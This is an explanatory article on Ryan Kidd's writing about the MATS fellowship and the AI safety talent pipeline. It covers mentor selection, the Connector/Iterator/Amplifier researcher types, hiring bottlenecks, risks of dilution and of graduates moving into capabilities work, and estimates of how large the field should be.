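# Ryan Kidd's writing on the AI safety talent pipeline and field-building

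## Who is Ryan Kidd, and how does he think AI safety researchers are trained?

Ryan Kidd is the CEO and a co-founder of MATS, a fellowship that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced ones for several months of supervised work. AI safety research aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm. MATS long stood for ML Alignment and Theory Scholars, but Kidd's 2026 biography gives the name as Machine Alignment, Transparency, and Security. Kidd did a PhD in physics at the University of Queensland from 2017 to 2023, and for three of those years organized the university's group for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Kidd lists becoming co-executive director of MATS in 2022 and CEO in 2026.

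Kidd also co-founded the London Initiative for Safe AI, a shared research centre, in 2023 and sits on its board. He is a "regrantor" at Manifund, a funding platform, meaning he gives away donors' money at his own discretion. In 2026 he joined the board of Catalyze Impact, which helps people start AI safety organizations.

These roles give him a stake in most of what he argues. Donors have a reason to fund MATS if they believe the field is short of trained researchers, and to fund Catalyze Impact if they believe it is short of founders. Kidd is open about this, and has written that he would pay for a "GiveWell for AI safety", an independent evaluator modelled on the charity assessor, if his conflict of interest were not so obvious. His position also lets him see thousands of applications and hear what mentors think of the people they supervise, which few of his critics can do.

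Kidd publishes mainly on two public discussion sites, LessWrong and the EA Forum. LessWrong began in 2009 as a site about human reasoning and became one of the main places where people debate the risks of AI. The EA Forum is a similar site for effective altruism. Readers of both sites vote posts and comments up or down. Posts appear without needing peer review, and readers criticize them in the comments, where Kidd gives much of his reasoning in his replies.

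### How MATS works

An applicant first picks one or more of seven tracks, which range from empirical machine learning to policy, biosecurity and founding new organizations. For the cohort that starts in January 2027, MATS first asked for two written answers of 200 to 600 words, a 20-minute reasoning test and the names of two referees. Applicants who passed this stage on the empirical track then took one or two tests of technical skill and of research taste, the ability to choose promising questions and drop poor ones without guidance. Next, applicants chose "streams", each made up of one or more mentors with a shared research agenda. Mentors ranked the applicants they wanted, often after interviews and work tests, and MATS used the rankings from both sides to match applicants with mentors and decide its offers.

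The research phase lasts 10 to 12 weeks, normally full-time and in Berkeley or London. According to MATS's *Autumn 2026* program page, a fellow (a "scholar" in older documents) can expect at least an hour a week with the mentor. Most fellows also meet weekly with a research manager on the MATS staff, who helps with planning and obstacles. Some mentors assign the project and others let the fellow choose. Fellows usually submit a research plan midway and present their work at a symposium at the end. They can then apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, which about 80% of applicants get. Jobs tend to come through contacts made in the program. For example, fellows in the stream run by Anthropic's researchers often go on to Anthropic, OpenAI or the nonprofit Redwood Research.

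The program has grown quickly. The first full-scale cohort had 31 fellows and 7 mentors, according to MATS's *Summer 2022* page. The largest so far was planned to have 120 fellows and 100 mentors, according to its *Summer 2026* page. The number of mentors has grown much faster than the number of fellows, from one mentor for about every four fellows to nearly one each, though some of that probably reflects streams in which several mentors share their fellows. MATS moved to three cohorts a year in autumn 2026. By August 2026 it counted 631 alumni. It reported that 75% of those who finished before 2026 were working in AI safety or security, and that 10% of alumni had co-founded AI safety startups that were still active.

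### Acceleration over conversion

A training program can bring people into a field they would otherwise have stayed out of, which Kidd calls conversion, or speed up people already on their way into it, which he calls acceleration. MATS emphasizes acceleration.

He explained why in a reply to Arb Research, a consultancy that AI Safety Camp's organizers had commissioned to study the camp. The camp puts people into project teams for a few weeks. In *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)*, Holton and Yagudin (2024) reasoned that it should help the field mostly by producing researchers who would not otherwise have joined, and they estimated that 5–10% of participants plausibly become researchers.

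Kidd argues for the other approach partly because training takes a long time and many people drop out along the way. Much of what they need to learn is hard to write down, so they have to learn it by working with someone who already knows it, and the field has few people who can mentor them. If mentors' time is the limit, an hour spent on someone who is nearly a researcher yields more than one spent on someone who may never become one. Kidd added that MATS was then accepting about 15% of applicants, and that many of those it rejected were already very proficient researchers or engineers.

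Fellows get different amounts of apprenticeship. The guaranteed minimum of an hour a week is only ten or twelve hours over the main program. Some mentors give two or three times that, and the extension adds months, but other people must supply much of the training. MATS reports that alumni, asked years later, name their connections with other fellows as the largest influence on them. That fits Kidd's remark that researchers also benefit from a community and a curriculum, but it weakens the idea that the training depends entirely on the mentor.

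The argument also depends on what applicants would do without MATS. Kidd says junior researchers would apply for grants, move to a city where the field is concentrated and write to mentors who might never answer. Organizations with money to spend would still struggle to grow. Elsewhere, he was gloomier about rejected applicants. Someone rejected by Google can try another large company, he said, but AI safety has only 2,000 to 4,000 full-time workers and few alternatives. He thought the best option for many was a computer science PhD or an ordinary technology job.

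Fellows' own answers partly support him. MATS asked its winter 2023–24 cohort what they might have done instead, and let them pick several answers. Independent alignment research without a mentor, which is close to Kidd's picture, was chosen by 24%, and the same research with a mentor by 13%. But 21% chose working at a technology company outside alignment, and for them the fellowship looks more like conversion. The "close to ready" group also evidently includes many people near the start of their careers. Nearly half the winter cohort were still studying for a degree, and Kidd reports that the following summer's cohort of 90 had an average age of 27 and included 12 fellows who had finished a PhD.

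Acceleration also requires MATS to recognize who is close to ready, and applications are a poor guide. *MATS fellow selection* (2026), a statistical analysis of five cohorts, covers a summer 2026 round in which about 2,200 people applied. Language models graded the early stages, and MATS made about 120 offers. In three earlier cohorts, the information in applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings. Scores on CodeSignal, a commercial coding test, predicted who got in but had almost no relation to how mentors then rated them. Some of this is expected, because if nearly everyone admitted has a high score, the scores vary too little to explain differences in ratings. Still, MATS cannot tell its strong applicants apart very well, so luck must decide many of the places.

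Holton later described the two kinds of program as complements, with MATS as the next step for many people who have been through the camp. That seems right, and it means Kidd's argument that a program with few mentors should take people who are nearly ready depends on someone else bringing in newcomers. It is harder to say how much time MATS saves the people it admits. A trial that randomly admitted some of the qualified applicants would give the best answer. Kidd has made the strongest case he could for such a trial, while also asking what the field would gain from having the result 6 to 18 months later.

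### Keeping evaluation apart from support

Trainees in a small field often have to ask for help from the people who will later judge them. Kidd (2022) argued in *Air-gapping evaluation and support* that evaluation and support should be "air-gapped", like a computer with no connection to any network. Evaluators, such as employers and grantmakers, look for flaws and want as much information as possible. Supporters, such as counsellors, can help only if people feel safe admitting what is wrong. For example, someone with a drug problem may avoid treatment if their employer could find out. Evaluators can promise not to punish candour, but Kidd thought such a promise was hard to enforce convincingly. He wanted more confidential roles in effective altruism and AI safety, modelled on the community health team at the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main organizations.

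The commenters mostly accepted the distinction but questioned how it applied. One, calebp, had often seen applicants be very open with funders and hiring managers to help them decide well, and thought most support services were already separate. When asked for examples of the problem, Kidd had none he could share. Linda Linsefors defended the idea better than Kidd had. Linsefors used to tell evaluators everything but stopped, because an evaluator hears only part of the story and the applicant rarely gets a chance to correct a misunderstanding. But Linsefors pointed out that the community health team, which Kidd had used as his model, was not air-gapped.

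Another commenter, Linch, observed that managers routinely do both jobs. Kidd agreed that he had to balance them himself and suggested that this is why a human resources department should exist. D0TheMath replied that such departments are probably bad at support and that MATS should design something better from scratch. Kidd answered that he had only meant someone whose job is support.

Linch's point applies to MATS more than Kidd's replies suggest. The mentor helps a fellow most, and MATS decides who gets an extension using the mentor's evaluation and its own review of the proposed research. Fellows can take personal troubles to a separate community team that looks after their general well-being, but they have to take doubts about their research to someone with a say in their next 6 to 12 months of funding. This is hard to avoid in an apprenticeship, since the mentor knows the work best,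 so the air gap is easier to maintain for personal matters than for research.

### How MATS chooses its mentors

Mentors largely set what fellows work on, so MATS shapes the research it supports by choosing mentors. Its report on mentor selection, which Daniel Filan mainly wrote and Kidd managed and edited, covers the winter 2024–25 cohort. That round drew 87 prospective mentors, who together asked for 223 fellows when MATS expected to take 80. The staff, who did not claim to be expert in every branch of the field, relied on what they called a "chain of trust", in which MATS picks advisors, advisors pick mentors, and mentors pick fellows.

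MATS listed about 100 possible advisors and invited about 30, of whom 12 accepted. They came from research nonprofits, AI companies' safety teams, policy institutes and grantmakers. Each advisor gave applicants in areas they knew a rating from 1 to 10, suggested how many fellows each should have, and declared any conflicts of interest. The median applicant had four ratings. MATS generally accepted everyone who averaged 7 or more. It also accepted some applicants who averaged between 5 and 7 to make the research more varied, partly to offset biases it suspected among its advisors. It accepted one late applicant because they were very prominent in the field.

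The ratings changed the mix of research. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, accounted for 28% of applicants but 18% of accepted mentors. The share for oversight and control, which covers ways to supervise AI systems and limit the harm they could do, rose from 21% to 29%. A simple preference among advisors for their own subject does not explain the shift, since half worked on control and half also worked on interpretability. Fields with few advisors were more exposed to such a preference. Only one of the 12 advisors worked on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems.

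Competition for mentor places has since grown. MATS's *Summer 2025* page lists 115 prospective mentors and 57 who took part. The acceptance rate for mentors fell from 100% in summer 2022, when MATS had seven mentors, to 27% for winter 2026. The rate also depends on who applies and how many fellows MATS can house and pay, so the fall does not prove that mentors got better. It seems to conflict with Kidd's premise that mentors are scarce, unless only mentors whom the advisors rate highly are scarce.

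MATS at first kept its advisors' names secret. A reader commenting on the report objected that statistics about the advisors' employers and interests gave outsiders almost nothing to judge by. Kidd replied that MATS had promised the advisors anonymity. He compared the arrangement to anonymous peer review at academic journals, where reviewers can be frank without fear of reprisal and readers rely on the editors. In his comparison, the MATS team and its main funders were the editors. He allowed that a list of names without ratings might be enough, and said MATS would raise the idea with the advisors.

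Oliver Habryka, who runs the organization behind LessWrong, replied that the published statistics did not let him audit the chain of trust for himself. He suggested letting advisors choose whether to be named, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker, had done. He also disputed the comparison to anonymous peer review, saying that it has no great record and that reviewers were not anonymous for most of the history of science.

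MATS later adopted something close to Habryka's proposal. It named ten of the 12 advisors, because the other two had asked not to be named, and kept the ratings private. One of the ten was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who has himself supervised about 60 MATS fellows, so some of the people judging mentors were also mentors. MATS disregarded any ratings that advisors gave themselves, but an outsider needs the advisors' names as well as the statistics to check whether they favoured colleagues or research like their own. Kidd's worry about frankness applies much more to the individual ratings, which Habryka had not asked to see.

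### Kidd's main posts by date

Kidd's posts on training and field-building, the work of enlarging and supporting a research field, include:

- April 2022, *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022*: the announcement of that year's program.
- 5 December 2022, *Probably good projects for the AI safety ecosystem*: a list of organizations and contests that he wanted others to start.
- 26 December 2022, *Air-gapping evaluation and support*: the case for separating those who judge from those who help.
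- May 2023, *How MATS addresses "mass movement building" concerns*: the response by MATS to fears that the field was growing too fast.
- May 2024, *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*: a report with colleagues that sorts researchers into three types.
- September 2024, *Why I funded PIBBSS*: his reasons for giving $25,000 to another fellowship, which backs more speculative research.
- 2025, a post on founders: the argument that AI safety undervalues people who start organizations.

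## Which researchers does the field lack, and why are mentors scarce?

MATS decides what kinds of researcher to train partly by asking the people who hire them. In the winter and spring of 2024, its staff interviewed 31 senior researchers, heads of organizations, funders and others for 30 minutes to two hours each, and promised them anonymity. That May, yams (who posts under that name), Carson Jones and colleagues published the results as *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*. Jones and yams did most of the work, while Kidd set the scope, managed the project and edited the text.

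The project began as a test of the common claim that the field mainly lacks research leaders. The interviews only partly supported it. The claim held mostly for middle-sized organizations, and even there skill with people often mattered more than original insight.

### Connectors, Iterators and Amplifiers

The 2024 report sorts researchers into three types. A Connector links theory to experiment and often starts a new research agenda. Connectors can run experiments, but they choose them based on a theory they have worked out themselves. The report's examples are Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris, Evan Hubinger and Alex Turner. An Iterator is a strong experimentalist who runs many experiments quickly and learns from each one. Ethan Perez is the main example, followed by Neel Nanda, Chris Olah and Dan Hendrycks. An Amplifier knows enough to be useful as a researcher but does the most good as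 a manager or communicator. Amplifiers make up most of the staff of field-building organizations, including MATS.

yams and colleagues warn that few people fit one type exactly. Olah is a good example, since he helped to pioneer interpretability research, which sounds more like a Connector's work.

Employers' needs depended on their size and kind:

| Type of employer | Greatest need | Next greatest |
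|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at the largest AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Small organizations (under 10 staff) | Iterators | Machine learning engineers |
| Growing organizations (10–30 staff) | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

The AI companies had a long backlog of experiments and wanted people to run them. Most small organizations had formed around one Connector's idea and wanted help carrying it out, not a second Connector. At around 20 staff, they started to need Amplifiers. Funders of independent researchers had plenty of talented applicants but wanted more proposals on a few established topics. Academics also wanted Iterators most, though they valued Connectors more highly than the companies or small organizations did. One interviewee said their organization could use another "big ideas" person only if the ideas were really good.

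Connectors are also the hardest type to train. Someone with technical ability can become a useful Iterator in about six months, and organizations often hire Amplifiers from other industries. But people learn to reason about AI safety mainly by doing it, in long conversations with experts who have little time. Many MATS applicants still hoped to become Connectors, and the authors concluded that the field might be attracting too many inexperienced ones.

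MATS therefore decided to favour Iterators when choosing fellows, to avoid selection methods that screened out Amplifiers, and to give Connectors something closer to a residency than a bootcamp, without judging them on their early output. It favoured Iterators partly because they are easier to spot. According to the report, if two people got the same score on the CodeSignal coding test, the faster one was the better Iterator. A LessWrong commenter objected that such tests reward speed over quality and are easy to game, and someone replying on MATS's behalf largely agreed. MATS's later analysis of its own fellows also weakens the claim, since CodeSignal scores had almost no relation to mentors' ratings.

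### What a manager is worth

A member of Anthropic's interpretability team disputed the ranking for large AI companies. The commenter wrote that the team considered managers its most important hire and that its growth would likely depend on finding them.

One of the report's authors answered that a manager is worth 2.5 to 5 employees, because a manager makes room for 5 to 10 more Iterators and is responsible for about half of what the team produces. This assumes that the organization could not have hired those people without the manager and can find them once the manager arrives.

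By this reasoning, the commenter and the report can both be right. A manager may be the most valuable single hire, but each new team needs only one or two managers for every 5 to 10 Iterators, and a training program has to plan for how many of each are needed. Organizations also promote some managers from within, so a program needs to train even fewer.

The "half" is a way of sharing out credit, though, and nobody measured it. If the manager gets half the credit, the 5 to 10 Iterators share the other half, or half an employee each. One manager is then worth 5 to 10 Iterators, which supports the Anthropic commenter more strongly than the reply suggested. The ranking makes sense as a guide to how many people of each type to train, but not to whom a team should hire next.

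Another reader wondered whether more Iterators would soon run out of useful things to do, since if 100 people already work on interpretability, they have probably made most of the easy discoveries. The author replied that many interviewees wanted something like 50 Iterators, 10 Amplifiers to manage them and one or two Connectors, and that each agenda could probably absorb over 100 Iterators if it had the managers and the money. The author also guessed that five Iterators, one Amplifier and one Connector would together achieve more than 30 Iterators.

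### Why supervisors are scarce

John Teichman of MATS interviewed another 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and wrote up the results, with guidance and editing from Kidd. MATS describes the follow-up as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study.

It attributes the field's selective hiring to a shortage of senior researchers. Each can supervise only a few juniors before the quality of supervision falls, so an organization may have money for more staff and still be unable to take them on. Such an organization looks for people who need little supervision. A bad hire would use up time it can't spare, so it trusts direct experience of working with a candidate, or the word of a researcher it knows, over publications and interviews. References from ordinary academics count for little because, as one interviewee put it, "every professor says their students are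 brilliant."

This makes fellowships an important route into jobs, a finding that serves MATS's interests. But interviewees said three months was often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who did well only under close supervision. Some employers wanted mentors to write a standard evaluation of each fellow. Others suggested four-week trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many people but produce less research.

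The shortage also tends to perpetuate itself. Juniors become supervisors by doing supervised work, so organizations that hire only people who can already work alone train few of the supervisors they will need later. Some large organizations, however, could have supervised more people but could not get approval for the posts.

An outside review, *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), also finds that senior researchers and research managers are scarce. It is only partly independent, since it relies heavily on Teichman's work and Kidd gave feedback on it. Its most useful addition is an estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026, although many of the programs accept fewer than 3% of applicants. That is at least half the number of people Kidd thinks work in the entire field. If a manager can handle 5 to 10 people, hiring all the fellows would take 200 to 500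 more managers.

### How AI changes the demand

Teichman's interviewees expected AI to make senior people even more valuable. Experienced engineers notice when AI-written code is badly designed, while junior ones often accept it and build things that others must later rewrite. Organizations expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years. Most of the technical organizations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years. Teichman wrote in a comment that AI companies already wanted something like a mix of Connector and Iterator, or at least Iterators with exceptional research taste.

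Execution was already changing when Teichman did the interviews. MATS reports that some teams at leading AI companies described their processes as "completely changed" in three years, and that teams were moving towards AI agents that build entire software features on their own. A junior Iterator who mainly runs experiments that someone else designed now competes with these systems.

Someone still has to check what the agents produce, which supports the interviewees' view that people who can judge research will be in demand. Connectors are less certain to stay in demand for long, because research taste may be the next skill that AI acquires.

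### Research managers and rejected applicants

In January 2026 Kidd described the shortages to 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization. *The most overlooked roles in AI safety*, by 80,000 Hours, summarizes his view that research management is a substantial bottleneck, partly because people who care about AI safety usually want to do research themselves. A good research manager doesn't have to be a great researcher, and project managers and executive coaches can do the job well. Kidd also wanted more mid-career people and more executives, especially those who had run teams of 30 or more.

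Such managers can handle planning and personnel problems, which would free some of the senior researchers' time. But Teichman's interviewees also lacked people who could set a research agenda and judge junior researchers' results, which an executive coach cannot do.

Many people also want support jobs. Kidd reports that MATS hires only about 2% of applicants for operations roles, such as finance and human resources, and he thinks many of these roles need no special knowledge of AI safety. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* partly explains the low rate with anecdotal reports that many general jobs attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations. The review finds that the shortage is worst for senior operations staff, because experienced candidates often do not share the organization's mission and candidates who do are often junior.

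Kidd has also had to defend urging people to join a field that rejects most of them. He argues that the good extra people could do justifies the urgency, and that safety organizations are choosier than Google because they need rarer skills and more commitment to the mission. He blames the small number of jobs on a lack of founders, field-builders and grantmakers. In his first month in the field, someone told him that newcomers have to work out "what tier of god-tier you are", and he hopes the field will become more welcoming. He liked the idea of publishing application statistics but thought tailored advice for rejected applicants would be very expensive.

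This defence of the appeal is reasonable from the field's point of view. An organization gains from having more people to choose from, but the rejected applicants bear most of the burden. Publishing the odds would take little effort and would at least let applicants decide whether to take the risk.

### Is current demand the right guide?

A survey of employers leaves out organizations that do not exist yet. One commenter on the 2024 report said that asking organizations how many Connectors they needed was a bit like asking a company how many CEOs it wanted. An author replied that they had deliberately written little about the people needed to found new organizations. This gap matters most for Connectors because, according to the report, small organizations usually form around one. A Connector who founds an organization does not fill a vacancy, so the survey misses that part of the demand.

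Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who favours theoretical work on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), objected more broadly on LessWrong that the report, then called *Talent Needs in Technical AI Safety*, confused what existing teams want help with with what it would take to solve the problem. Benson-Tilsen compared mainstream research to looking for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. Benson-Tilsen's impression was that a couple of years earlier, nearly all experts would have agreed that their own alignment plans would not work. If so, newcomers who try other approaches may be more valuable than extra help with those plans. Benson-Tilsen wanted funders to let promising young people spend up to three years thinking about the problem from scratch.

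Kidd answered that "talent needs" in the report referred to existing jobs and grants. He said the report described the market without endorsing it, and he thought pretending that there were many openings for theorists would help nobody. Benson-Tilsen accepted his explanation of the phrase but still disagreed about the priorities. After another reader called the title misleading, MATS changed it to refer to the needs of safety *teams*.

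A commenter who supported Benson-Tilsen asked readers to imagine a field with 10,000 researchers in interpretability and 10 in agent foundations. Nearly all the jobs, money and ideas for further work would be in interpretability, and nearly all the researchers would call it the most promising area. A program that trained people for the available jobs would send almost everyone into interpretability, even if agent foundations were more important. Those people would produce quick, easily understood results, which would attract more funding and create more jobs of the same kind. The commenter wanted MATS to try to correct the field's direction instead of following it.

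The example shows that the number of vacancies reflects the size of a research area, not its value, but it does not show that the field is now working on the wrong things. In a later discussion of MATS, one person argued that most senior researchers have more good ideas than they can carry out, and another replied that the field lacks ideas likely to solve alignment. If the first is right, the field needs iterators, but if the second is right, iterators mostly speed up work that will not be enough to solve alignment. Employers cannot settle this, because most already believe in the agendas they are hiring for. MATS's advisors on mentor selection have a similar limitation, since they come largely from established organizations.

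Kidd pointed out that MATS had backed theorists, including Vanessa Kosoy and John Wentworth, and said that agent foundations was especially short of good mentors. He doubted that long stipends would work without mentors, useful feedback and other support. He said he would consider funding exploratory PhDs, or a revival of Refine, an earlier program for people developing new approaches to alignment. Benson-Tilsen thought few PhD supervisors would give a student real freedom to explore.

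LessWrong's page *All of Ryan Kidd's Comments + Replies* includes a better argument for Iterators, where Kidd observes that new research directions often emerge while people are working on old ones. But he says this of directions within the current paradigm, and Benson-Tilsen complains that the paradigm itself is inadequate.

### Do easier problems attract weaker researchers?

Wentworth thinks the direction of research also affects who joins. In a discussion with Kidd about fellowship pay, Wentworth, who works on foundational theory, argued that people crowd into oversight, control and the testing of AI models because these are easier than foundational theory, and that stronger researchers prefer the harder problems. To Wentworth, fellows at PIBBSS, a smaller program with more speculative research, seemed the most competent overall, a judgment based mainly on how smart people seemed in conversation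 or when presenting their work.

Kidd disagreed with nearly all of this. He did not think skill was the same thing in every area, that the popular areas were easier, or that theory got less money mainly because fewer people were good enough to do it. He thought the difference in funding came from researchers' views of the problem and how clearly they could define a project. He also thought it was unfair to compare PIBBSS with MATS, since PIBBSS had 12 fellows in its last cohort and MATS had 90. The 12 oldest MATS fellows had a median age of 35, and several PIBBSS fellows had also been through MATS.

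Wentworth suggested comparing fellows' scores on standardized university entrance tests across research areas. MATS did not collect those scores, and many applicants got full marks on the tests it did use, so those tests could not tell the strongest applicants apart. Neither Wentworth nor Kidd had evidence that could settle the question, because Wentworth's impressions are hard to check and Kidd's age figures show only that MATS also had some older fellows.

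Jeremy, a commenter on Kidd's 2025 post about founders, wrote that MATS had got rid of almost all its mentors who worked on the real problems of alignment and replaced them with people working on easy, useless ones. A few hours later he added that his comment was aggressive, low-effort and too highly rated. Kidd replied that Jeremy meant two mentors, both of whom did important research. He said one had seemed to want an engineering assistant more than a fellow to train. Kidd called the decision tough and said MATS had made it with advice from its selection committee and feedback from past fellows. He said he had offered both mentors help with hiring.

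Jeremy confirmed that these were the two he meant and said he did not know the details. He called MATS the most impressively well-run organization he had encountered. But he still held Kidd responsible for choosing better research than the field as a whole does, and did not accept deferring to a committee as an excuse. He appreciated that Kidd was willing to defend the choices themselves.

Two departures are weak evidence about a program with dozens of mentors, but the mix of mentors does seem to have changed. Another commenter counted five mentors in a recent MATS track on "agency" and found that only two worked on the underlying theory. By the same rough count, an early cohort had six such theorists among fewer mentors overall.

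### Why Kidd funded PIBBSS

Kidd has acknowledged that MATS is badly suited to training Connectors. In *Why I funded PIBBSS* (2024), written after he had given the program $25,000, he said a Connector ideally needs 12 to 24 months, while MATS then offered 10 weeks and an optional four-month extension. MATS also chose fellows to suit its mentors' preferences, not for their original ideas, and mostly taught scientific and engineering skills. He thought MATS had the better overall strategy, but that the field also needed speculative research in case AI turned out to be more dangerous than he expected. He admired PIBBSS for helping experienced academics from other subjects move into AI safety, such as Gabriel Weil, who studies how the law could make AI companies liable for harm.

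MATS has since lengthened its extension to 6 to 12 months, which brings the program's total length close to Kidd's ideal. But mentors still choose the fellows, so the program remains a hard place for someone whose ideas do not fit an existing agenda. If Connectors take a year or two to train, a program that waits until employers advertise for them will also start too late.

Kidd's main reservation about PIBBSS was that it might be moving towards mainstream interpretability, where there was more funding. He urged it to "embrace the weird". A PIBBSS co-founder, who had recently stepped down as its leader, replied that the program was changing for a different reason. After two years, the co-founder was not entirely happy with its research and had seen many intriguing theories come to nothing because researchers never had to make them precise enough for an experiment. The co-founder wanted 10–15%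 of fellows to do experimental machine learning, but thought that more than 20% might spoil what was distinctive about the program. This is better evidence for the value of experiments than employers' preferences are, because the co-founder had set out to support theory.

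## Can the field grow fast without losing quality or speeding up AI capabilities?

Even a program that trains the right kinds of researcher can do harm if it trains them too fast. In *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), Kidd recalls an influential 2022 memo against "mass movement building" in AI safety, though he does not give its author or title. The concern was dilution, which means that a field's average quality or understanding falls when newcomers arrive faster than anyone can teach them.

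By May 2023, critics had two more worries about programs like his. The field might not have jobs for everyone the programs trained, and some graduates might go into capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful rather than safer. In a MATS post that month, Kidd accepted all three worries as real and explained what the program was doing about them.

### Kidd's answers in 2023

Kidd replied that some alumni create jobs. Three had already started teams or organizations that hired other people, and he expected more employers and funders to arrive as interest in AI grew. He also counted alumni who went back to academia or industry as successes if they did more alignment-related work there or gained skills that a safety organization might later want. Some of them surely do return to safety work, but nearly everyone gains some skill in a few months of research, so almost no outcome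 would count as a failure by this standard.

On capabilities, Kidd thought most fellows would have worked in AI even without MATS. The median fellow was a graduate student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics, and only 10% were undergraduates. MATS also tried to deter people who had no interest in safety by advertising mainly within the AI safety community, asking applicants hard questions about safety and paying much less than an industry internship.

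A commenter called these precautions counterproductive, arguing that by 2023 everyone knew AI was the field to enter for money or status. MATS agreed that it was probably not adding to the hype, and it had begun to advertise on Twitter and YouTube. It still planned to select for motivation, because the chance to work with scientists from leading AI companies would also attract people who only wanted a career in AI.

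Kidd then estimated that one additional median fellow working on safety offsets 5 to 10 additional median capabilities researchers. He reasoned that most capabilities researchers "do pointless stuff like image generation" and that safety had more easy discoveries left. If so, a cohort that sent five people into capabilities would cancel out the work of at most one safety researcher, and MATS would do more good than harm even if four out of five fellows went into capabilities.

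The argument therefore depends entirely on the estimate, and Kidd did not show how he arrived at it. The estimate also compares median researchers, while the critics worried about fellows who join a leading AI company and help build its main models. One such fellow could easily speed up AI more than ten people working on image generation.

Kidd wrote about dilution mostly as a problem of fellows accepting their mentors' assumptions too readily. MATS told fellows to "download but don't defer", meaning they should learn how a mentor sees the problem without taking that view on trust. Each fellow had to write a research plan that named a specific danger from AI and explained how the project would reduce it. MATS also housed fellows from different streams together so that they would argue with one another.

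One commenter pointed out that Kidd had conflated two opposing problems, too much deference and too many naive opinions. Naive opinions come partly from newcomers who learn from one another instead of from experienced people. Kidd had argued that spending far more time with peers than with mentors helps protect fellows against deference, but it also makes naivety more likely. MATS replied that mentorship was critical to the program and that it had generally not accepted fellows without a mentor.

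### Does the ratio of researchers matter?

Another commenter later defended MATS with hypothetical numbers. Suppose the world has 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and MATS sends 500 people into each group. The ratio falls from 10:1 to 7:1 (10,500 to 1,500), which the commenter thought much better, even though half of the graduates work on capabilities. By this reasoning, growth helps as long as fewer than ten people go into capabilities for each one who goes into safety, a threshold that matches the top of Kidd's range.

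Whether the ratio is the right measure depends on what kind of work safety requires. Suppose building dangerous AI takes 100,000 person-years of capabilities research. With 10,000 capabilities researchers, it arrives in ten years, by which time 1,000 safety researchers have done 10,000 person-years of work. With the extra people, it arrives in about nine and a half years, but the safety researchers have done about 14,300 person-years.

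If safety depends only on the total amount of work, the world is better off. But governments have nearly six months less to pass laws, and researchers have that much less time for work they must do in sequence. The argument holds only if relative numbers matter more than absolute speed.

Someone replying in the same discussion questioned who should count as a safety researcher. Some alignment work makes current models behave well but may not work on much more capable ones. If it also helps companies build those models sooner, the people doing it should count at least partly as capabilities researchers in the ratio.

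Someone replying for MATS later put the break-even point closer to 100 capabilities researchers for each safety researcher, but said 10 "isn't crazy". They gave no calculation either. The estimates range from 5 to 100, so they are best read as guesses, and the number of alumni who work on capabilities still matters.

### Where alumni go

MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs in 2024. Richards reported that 49% of respondents were working or interning on AI alignment or control and 29% were doing alignment research independently. One respondent (1.4%) reported working on capabilities.

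MATS first published a figure of 7% for capabilities. Kidd explained in a correction that this included two people who had finished the program too late to belong in the report and two who had answered after MATS collected its data. Including the two late respondents would give 3 out of 74, or 4.1%, but Kidd thought this would be misleading because MATS had also left out several other alumni who answered late.

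*MATS alumni impact analysis*, the full report, quotes the three alumni describing their jobs. One was on the pretraining team at Anthropic, which does the first and largest stage of training a model. Another, also at Anthropic, did "alignment and pretraining", and the third worked on startups meant to improve AI safety. The startup work hardly belongs in the category, but the other two jobs were close to the work that critics feared most.

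The survey was answered by 72 people, or 46% of those eligible, so it leaves out about 85 alumni. Those who had left AI safety may have been less likely to reply. The 29% who worked independently are also relevant to the worry about jobs, because their share suggests that organizations did not have positions for everyone.

Newer figures are also uncertain. In November 2025 Kidd estimated that about 80% of alumni worked on AI safety and about 2% worked on capabilities at leading AI companies. The reply that moved the break-even point to 100 also gave a ratio of 8 alumni in safety jobs to 1 in capabilities jobs. If 80% work on safety, that ratio implies that about 10% work on capabilities, five times Kidd's figure. Both can be right only if most of that 10% work outside the leading companies.

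Another survey, run by MATS in the third quarter of 2025, received 123 responses, mostly from engaged and successful alumni. According to MATS's summary, 50–80% or more of respondents in each cohort worked for AI safety organizations, but its table gives 83–100%. The published results do not separate safety from capabilities work at the leading companies, so we can't tell from them how many respondents worked on capabilities.

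### How large should the field be?

In 2025 Kidd tried to estimate how many people AI safety needs. He assumed that making very powerful AI safe is as hard as the Apollo program, which he put at 90,000 engineers and scientists working for nine years, or 810,000 person-years. He used AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's idea that AI systems that are probably safe to use could make research 30 times faster. He also assumed a gap of about three years between AI that can do 20% of cognitive work and AI that can do all of it, a figure he took from Tom Davidson, who studies how quickly AI might advance.

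Each researcher would then do the equivalent of 30 × 3 = 90 years of work, so the task would need 810,000 ÷ 90 = 9,000 researchers. That is roughly two to four times the number of people Kidd thinks now work in the field full-time, and not all of them are researchers.

The answer depends heavily on the comparison with Apollo. Another commenter on the size of the field listed the Human Genome Project, which had about 3,000 researchers and ran from 1990 to 2003. If all of them worked on it throughout, that is 39,000 person-years, and the same calculation gives about 430 researchers, fewer than the field already has. The commenter's most extreme example was the law of gravitation, which took one person, Newton.

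Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, liked the spirit of the exercise but found it "a bit too wacky to be that informative". He thought Greenblatt's and Davidson's predictions were inconsistent with each other, so Kidd could not simply multiply them. Shlegeris also saw no good reason to use Apollo as the measure of difficulty, or to set the deadline at the point where AI can do everything.

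Garrett Baker, another commenter, cited the software engineers' saying that nine pregnant women cannot make a baby in one month. Some research has to happen in sequence because each step depends on the last, and a calculation that ignores this will always show that the field has too few people. Baker argued that if sequential work is the real limit, the field should accept slower growth to attract people who are better at it.

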